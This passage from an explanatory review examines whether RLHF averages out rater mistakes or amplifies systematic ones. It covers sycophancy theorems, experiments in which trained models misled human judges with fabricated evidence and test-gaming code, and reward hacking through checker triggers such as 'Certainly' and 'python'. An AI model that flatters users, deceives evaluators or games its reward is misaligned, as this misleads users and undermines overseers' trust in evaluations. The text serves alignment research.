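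Comparing the two right answers would separate taste from error. Suppose raters who don't know that both are right choose the polished version 69% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.8. If a second group is told that both are right and chooses it 55% of the time, the gap falls to 0.2. That 0.2 is taste, and the other 0.6 came from assuming that the polished answer was more likely to be correct. Repeating some pairs after a delay would measure how often raters contradict themselves. Having several informed raters judge each pair would show how much they still disagree with each other.

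Raters in an experiment would also need the time, tools and pay they have in real annotation work. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took a few seconds to compare clips of simulated robots, while the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment spent about 20 minutes on each question. Rushing raters would exaggerate their mistakes, and giving them unusually long would make ordinary labels look more reliable than they are.

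## Whether training averages errors out or seeks them

A rater bias that affects only a few kinds of question could determine how a trained model answers them, because training makes high-scoring answers more common regardless of why they scored well. Defenders of the noise model expect mistakes to cancel out over many comparisons, while critics expect training to favor answers that benefit from the mistakes that don't. Each side is right about some mistakes, and a short calculation can distinguish the two cases.

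### How training changes the rate of a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false belief. Their main theorem covers any behaviour that an answer may or may not show. Let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. As explained earlier, idealised training reweights the starting model's answers by e^(r/τ), where r is the learned reward and τ is the penalty weight. It follows that

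rate after training − rate before = Cov(g, e^(r/τ)) / E[e^(r/τ)]

where the covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes along with a high e^(r/τ) in those answers. Because g is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[e^(r/τ)]

Here p is the starting rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) among answers with and without the behaviour.

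Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Suppose also that corrections are truly better by 1. With accurate labels, corrections would lead by 1 in the learned reward. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random cuts that lead to 0.57, as in the earlier two-answer example. If raters favour agreement strongly enough to reverse the order, agreeing answers might lead by 0.6. The table shows the share of answers that agree with the claim after training. A smaller τ means more optimisation pressure.

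| τ | Accurate labels | A fifth flipped at random | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 12.4% | 31.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 7.4% | 45.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 83.4% |

For the shared bias at τ = 1, m₁ is 1.82, m₀ is 1 and the overall average is 1.16, so the rate rises by 0.16 × 0.82 / 1.16, or 11.3 percentage points.

Random label flips shrink the better response's lead, but further optimization makes up for this, and the flips contain no pattern for the model to learn. If evaluators share a bias toward agreement, further optimization makes the model agree more.

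When pressure is weak, e^(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the change in the rate is roughly Cov(g, r)/τ. Whether the rate rises or falls then depends only on whether answers with the behaviour have a higher average reward than answers without it.

Average rewards can mislead under strong pressure, which favours the highest-scoring answers of each kind. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of the change reverses as pressure grows. Swapping the two groups in their example gives a more worrying result. In the swapped version, every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% are so persuasive that they score 3. Agreeing answers therefore average only 0.15. At τ = 1, the weakest pressure of the three tried here, training reduces agreement from 20% to 15%, so a developer who tried only that setting would see sycophancy fall. But agreement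 rises to 42% at τ = 0.5 and to 97% at τ = 0.25, where nearly all the model's answers are of the persuasive kind.

Developers can also apply pressure without any training, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in rate = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters here. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the selected answer agrees unless all N answers are corrections, so agreement rises from 20% to 59% with N = 4 and to 97% with N = 16. A lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10.

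### When rater bias becomes a reward gap

The theorem takes the learned reward as given. To relate that reward to raters' choices, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. They average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits raters' choices, this average equals the average learned reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers, because fitted reward gaps are log-odds, as in the derivation of r + λp. Weak training therefore increases agreement exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

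Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 80% of them beat corrections 65% of the time, and the other 20%, which are crude flattery, win only 5% of the time. They win 53% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or about −0.09. Despite the lower average, training at τ = 1 would still raise agreement from 20% to 27%, because it drops the crude flattery and keeps the agreeing answers that raters like.

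Real choices never fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average then guarantees a higher average reward for agreement only if it exceeds a margin that grows with the misfit. They give a four-answer example in which the average is positive but the fitted reward favours corrections.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeable answer may feel more supportive or because they may share the question writer's misconception. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture, which developers could test cheaply by having a second group of people label the same answers.

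### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Whenever the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts from the reward of each agreeing answer

τ · ln(m₁ / m₀)

or nothing if this is negative. In the example with a shared bias, the penalty is 0.6 at every τ. It cancels the lead of the agreeing answers and returns their rate to 20%. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

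The penalty prevents training from making things worse, but it does not achieve the 8% rate that accurate labels would have produced at τ = 1. It also requires the developer to recognise both agreement and false beliefs, and a developer who can do that could correct many of the labels directly. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model may learn to exploit mistakes in the agreement detector, and they leave testing the penalty to future work.

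Penalising one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a learned reward and subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

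Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether correcting the reward removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The developer can tell the difference by testing the answers the model gives after training, provided the tests measure more than the targeted bias. Of the 30 published corrections they surveyed, none had enough reported results to rule out that the bias had moved.

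### Reward models that favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. In some prompts, the user added a guess to a question, for example writing "I think the answer is Yes" after asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

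The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three reward models. Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, which fits the defenders' view that learned rewards usually rank answers correctly, but the exceptions are common enough to matter.

The researchers next divided the prompts by whether agreement scored higher and applied best-of-N to a separate language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. A publicly available version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before that training.

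The best-of-N result mainly confirms the algebra, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It does not show that rater bias caused the reward to favour agreement. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the more encouraging style higher. A network can also learn a preference that was not in its labels, as Wu's reward models did with length.

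### Testing trained models on people

A learned reward can be wrong in ways that people would notice at once. Critics worry more about answers that also mislead people. The main experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models in the usual way, then had people judge answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

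In the first task, reading comprehension, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions with known answers.

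Wen and colleagues trained the reading model on two rewards. One was fitted to judgements that people had made, without a time limit, of arguments about similar passages. The other was fitted to about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt and choose between two models' answers. There were too few human judgements to fit a reward for programming, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's.

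Training barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how it affected people's judgements. The false-positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
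| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while accuracy stayed almost flat and people accepted more wrong answers, which is deceptive inflation as defined earlier. In the first row, the error rate rose much more than approval. Accepting more wrong answers raises both figures, so the difference means that after training the arguments also led people to reject more of the right answers.

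After training, the reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas before training it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so the students relied more on running tests. One program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set.

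The result does not seem to come from a few gullible judges or from fatigue. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model's answers. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and the freelancers used their full three minutes either way.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge their answers to a subset of 160 questions. The models became more accurate. People's approval rose slightly or fell, and their false-positive rate rose much less than in the earlier experiment. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone made wrong answers more convincing. The comparison is imperfect for the reading task, though, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on the model's arguments, which often left people unsure.

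The experiment used small models and strict time limits, so its percentages may not apply to current systems or to raters with more time. The programming reward used no human labels, although its flaws resembled those of the students' tests. The rewards in the reading task came from people, but the researchers did not vary the kind of mistakes those people made. Some of the rewards' flaws may have come from fitting a network to limited data.

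Later work, including Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, has extended these findings to other settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatically computed rewards, one of which found a similar problem with AI judges. Models trained to score well with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them, reaching a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. Evaluating a model with a stronger judge therefore does not always reveal flaws that a weaker judge rewarded during training.

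### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

The cleanest comparison of random and systematic errors uses arithmetic instead of human judgements. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add and subtract long decimals in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check every answer exactly, so the researchers could add errors of their choice to the checker and still know how well the model was doing.

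Training used a form of reinforcement learning that generates four answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
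| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo scored 13.5 percentage points lower when the checker rejected half of the right answers. Systematic false negatives also did little lasting damage, because the models learned to avoid whatever made the checker reject their answers. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic.

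False positives that the models could trigger were far more harmful. When "Certainly" triggered the reward, the models began their answers with the word and then did the arithmetic more or less as usual. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, the four answers to a question no longer differed in score, so training had nothing left to reinforce and accuracy stopped rising. When "python" triggered the reward, the models wrote imitation Python code and an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

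The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. In another test, one checker accepted wrong answers close to the truth on either side, and a second accepted only those on one side. The second checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, apparently because it consistently pushed them in one direction, towards either overestimates or underestimates.

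Egashira and colleagues looked for a better predictor by training OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was common and tended to appear in worse answers. Accuracy stalled when the phrase tended to appear in better answers, even if it was rare at first. Rare phrases that tended to appear in worse answers usually disappeared before the model learned to exploit them. A bias towards something that usually accompanies good answers, such as a confident style, is therefore unlikely to disappear by itself, though it may make accuracy stall rather than collapse.

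Using an exact checker on one training step in ten was enough to overcome most of the stalls, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half of the steps. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Where random errors do harm

Random false positives and false negatives multiply the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by

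1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

This extends the factor 1 − 2ε from the algebra of flipped labels to cases where the two rates differ. A positive factor keeps the direction of learning correct, but Gupta and Joshi found several limits to the claim that random errors only slow learning.

One is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty stays the same size while the reward gap shrinks, so training settles at a worse compromise, and more training steps may not help. The middle column of the sycophancy table shows the same effect, with 12.4% agreement at τ = 1 compared with 8.4% for accurate labels. In one study with such a penalty and a fixed training budget, random flips reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. Part of this loss may have come from the training setup, because restoring clipping, a standard safeguard, recovered about 6 points.

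Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning. This evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

The review also identifies systematic errors that training does not push the model toward. A wrong answer key is a systematic error tied to the question, so the model cannot make the key wrong by changing its style. In one study, replacing correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when a tenth were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. In another, incomplete software tests raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the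 model did not learn to exploit them further over 800 steps. Training pushes a model toward an error only if the error depends on something the model already does at least occasionally and can do more often.

Plausible answers meet both conditions. A language model can easily vary its tone, level of detail and number of citations, and its answers already differ in these ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in an AI judge. Models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and did so sooner when the bias was more closely tied to the task.

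### How far this carries to human raters

All the results from Egashira and colleagues concern automatic checkers, and people would not behave like the checker that accepted "python". A rater who looked at the output would reject invented code in place of arithmetic, so extreme collapses are less likely when people keep judging new outputs. Wen and colleagues' trained models are more relevant because they made mistakes that people missed on inspection.

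People are also less consistent than a checker. Egashira and colleagues repeated their tests with triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" earned a false reward in 80% of cases, learning was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the trigger at all. A defender of the noise model could argue that human biases resemble the 50% case, since few sway every rater every time.

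But the models in those tests could learn to give correct answers, which always earned the reward. When a model cannot solve a question, inventing an answer can earn more reward than admitting ignorance, as in the earlier question-answering example. Raters may also be least able to check answers to the questions that models find hardest.

Egashira and colleagues' checkers gave a false positive the same reward as a right answer, but in preference learning a wrong answer can score higher. If 55% of raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain right one, the fitted reward is 0.2 higher for the wrong answer. The reward model then scores the wrong answer higher every time, even though 45% of raters preferred the right one. At τ = 0.1, the 0.2 difference makes the wrong answer 7.4 times as likely as the right one if the starting model gave them equally often.

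The checker experiments therefore support the critics' account of the mechanism. Whether training pushes a model toward an error depends on the error's direction and on how easily the model can produce what triggers it, and an overall error rate measures neither. The experiments provide much less evidence about how severe the effect would be with human raters, which depends on how often raters prefer the wrong answer and on whether the model can produce a right one.

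### Why a panel of judges is not enough

Averaging several judges' scores seems a natural defence, since a model would then have to fool all of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much it helps. Suppose there are n judges whose errors each have variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between any two judges. The error in their average score has variance

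σ² · (1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n)

If the judges err independently, the correlation ρ between their errors is zero, and the variance of their average score falls towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the variance from σ² to 0.625σ², the same reduction as 1.6 independent judges would give, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5σ².

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives a confident answer 2 extra points, the differences between their scores stay the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't separate a shared error from real quality, just as comparisons alone couldn't. A developer who sends only disputed answers to an expert would miss the answers that every judge gets wrong in the same way.

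Shared error can inflate the winning score more when a developer searches through more answers. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of K answers, and the errors have roughly normal tails, that answer's score is expected to overstate its quality by at most √(2v · ln K), apart from any fixed offset, where v is the variance of the panel's error. If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, an unlimited panel choosing among 256 answers has the same bound as a single judge choosing among 16.

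Automatic judges share many of their errors. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a study that Gupta and Joshi cite estimated that nine leading AI judges were worth about two. The first figure may be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that the whole panel shares.

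Panels still helped a little. When Afrin and Shihab selected the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems, a panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and its scores overstated quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly improved on a plain average. The language model that wrote the answers could solve only 3% of the problems, so the gains might differ for a stronger model.

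The same algebra applies to human raters, although these measurements do not. Adding one person who has time to check an answer improves a panel more than adding ten who don't, because that person's errors have a different cause from the others'.

### An experiment with human labels

No experiment described here has trained models on real raters' mistakes and on random mistakes at the same rate, then compared the results. Wen and colleagues came closest with their control trained on true correctness. A decisive version would start with questions that have known answers but that ordinary raters cannot quickly check. Raters would compare pairs of answers, and the researchers would fit four reward models to the same pairs with different labels:

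- the raters' own labels
- correct labels
- correct labels with random flips, at the raters' overall error rate
- the raters' own labels, except that a coin toss decides the kinds of pair on which most raters were wrong

Suppose raters are wrong on 8% of easy pairs and 56% of hard ones, and a quarter of the pairs are hard. Their overall error rate is 20%. Random flips at that rate would leave 80% of labels on hard pairs correct, giving a fitted reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the right answer. The raters' own labels would give a gap of −0.24, which favours the wrong answer. Labelling the hard pairs by coin toss would give a gap of about zero, so comparing training on those labels with training on the raters' labels would show whether the direction of the mistakes does harm beyond the loss of information.

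The researchers would then train the same language model on each reward at several levels of optimisation pressure. At each level they would measure true accuracy and have new raters judge the trained model's answers. If training averages out rater mistakes, the model trained on raters' labels should perform similarly to the one trained on random flips, and more pressure should improve both. If training reinforces answers that exploit the mistakes, the model trained on raters' labels should gain approval without gaining accuracy on hard questions, and the difference should widen as pressure increases. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 50% to 60% with 80% power would take about 390 independent judgements of wrong answers for each model.

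The experiment would need several model families and repeated training runs, because tolerance to noise varies so much between models. The researchers should also track confidence, length and agreement together, in case optimization pressure shifts from one to another.

In a second round, the researchers could test the defenders' best remedy by having raters compare the trained models' new answers, adding those labels to the data, and training again. The false-positive rate should fall if raters notice the new tricks, but if the tricks fool them, the new labels will reward the same answers again.
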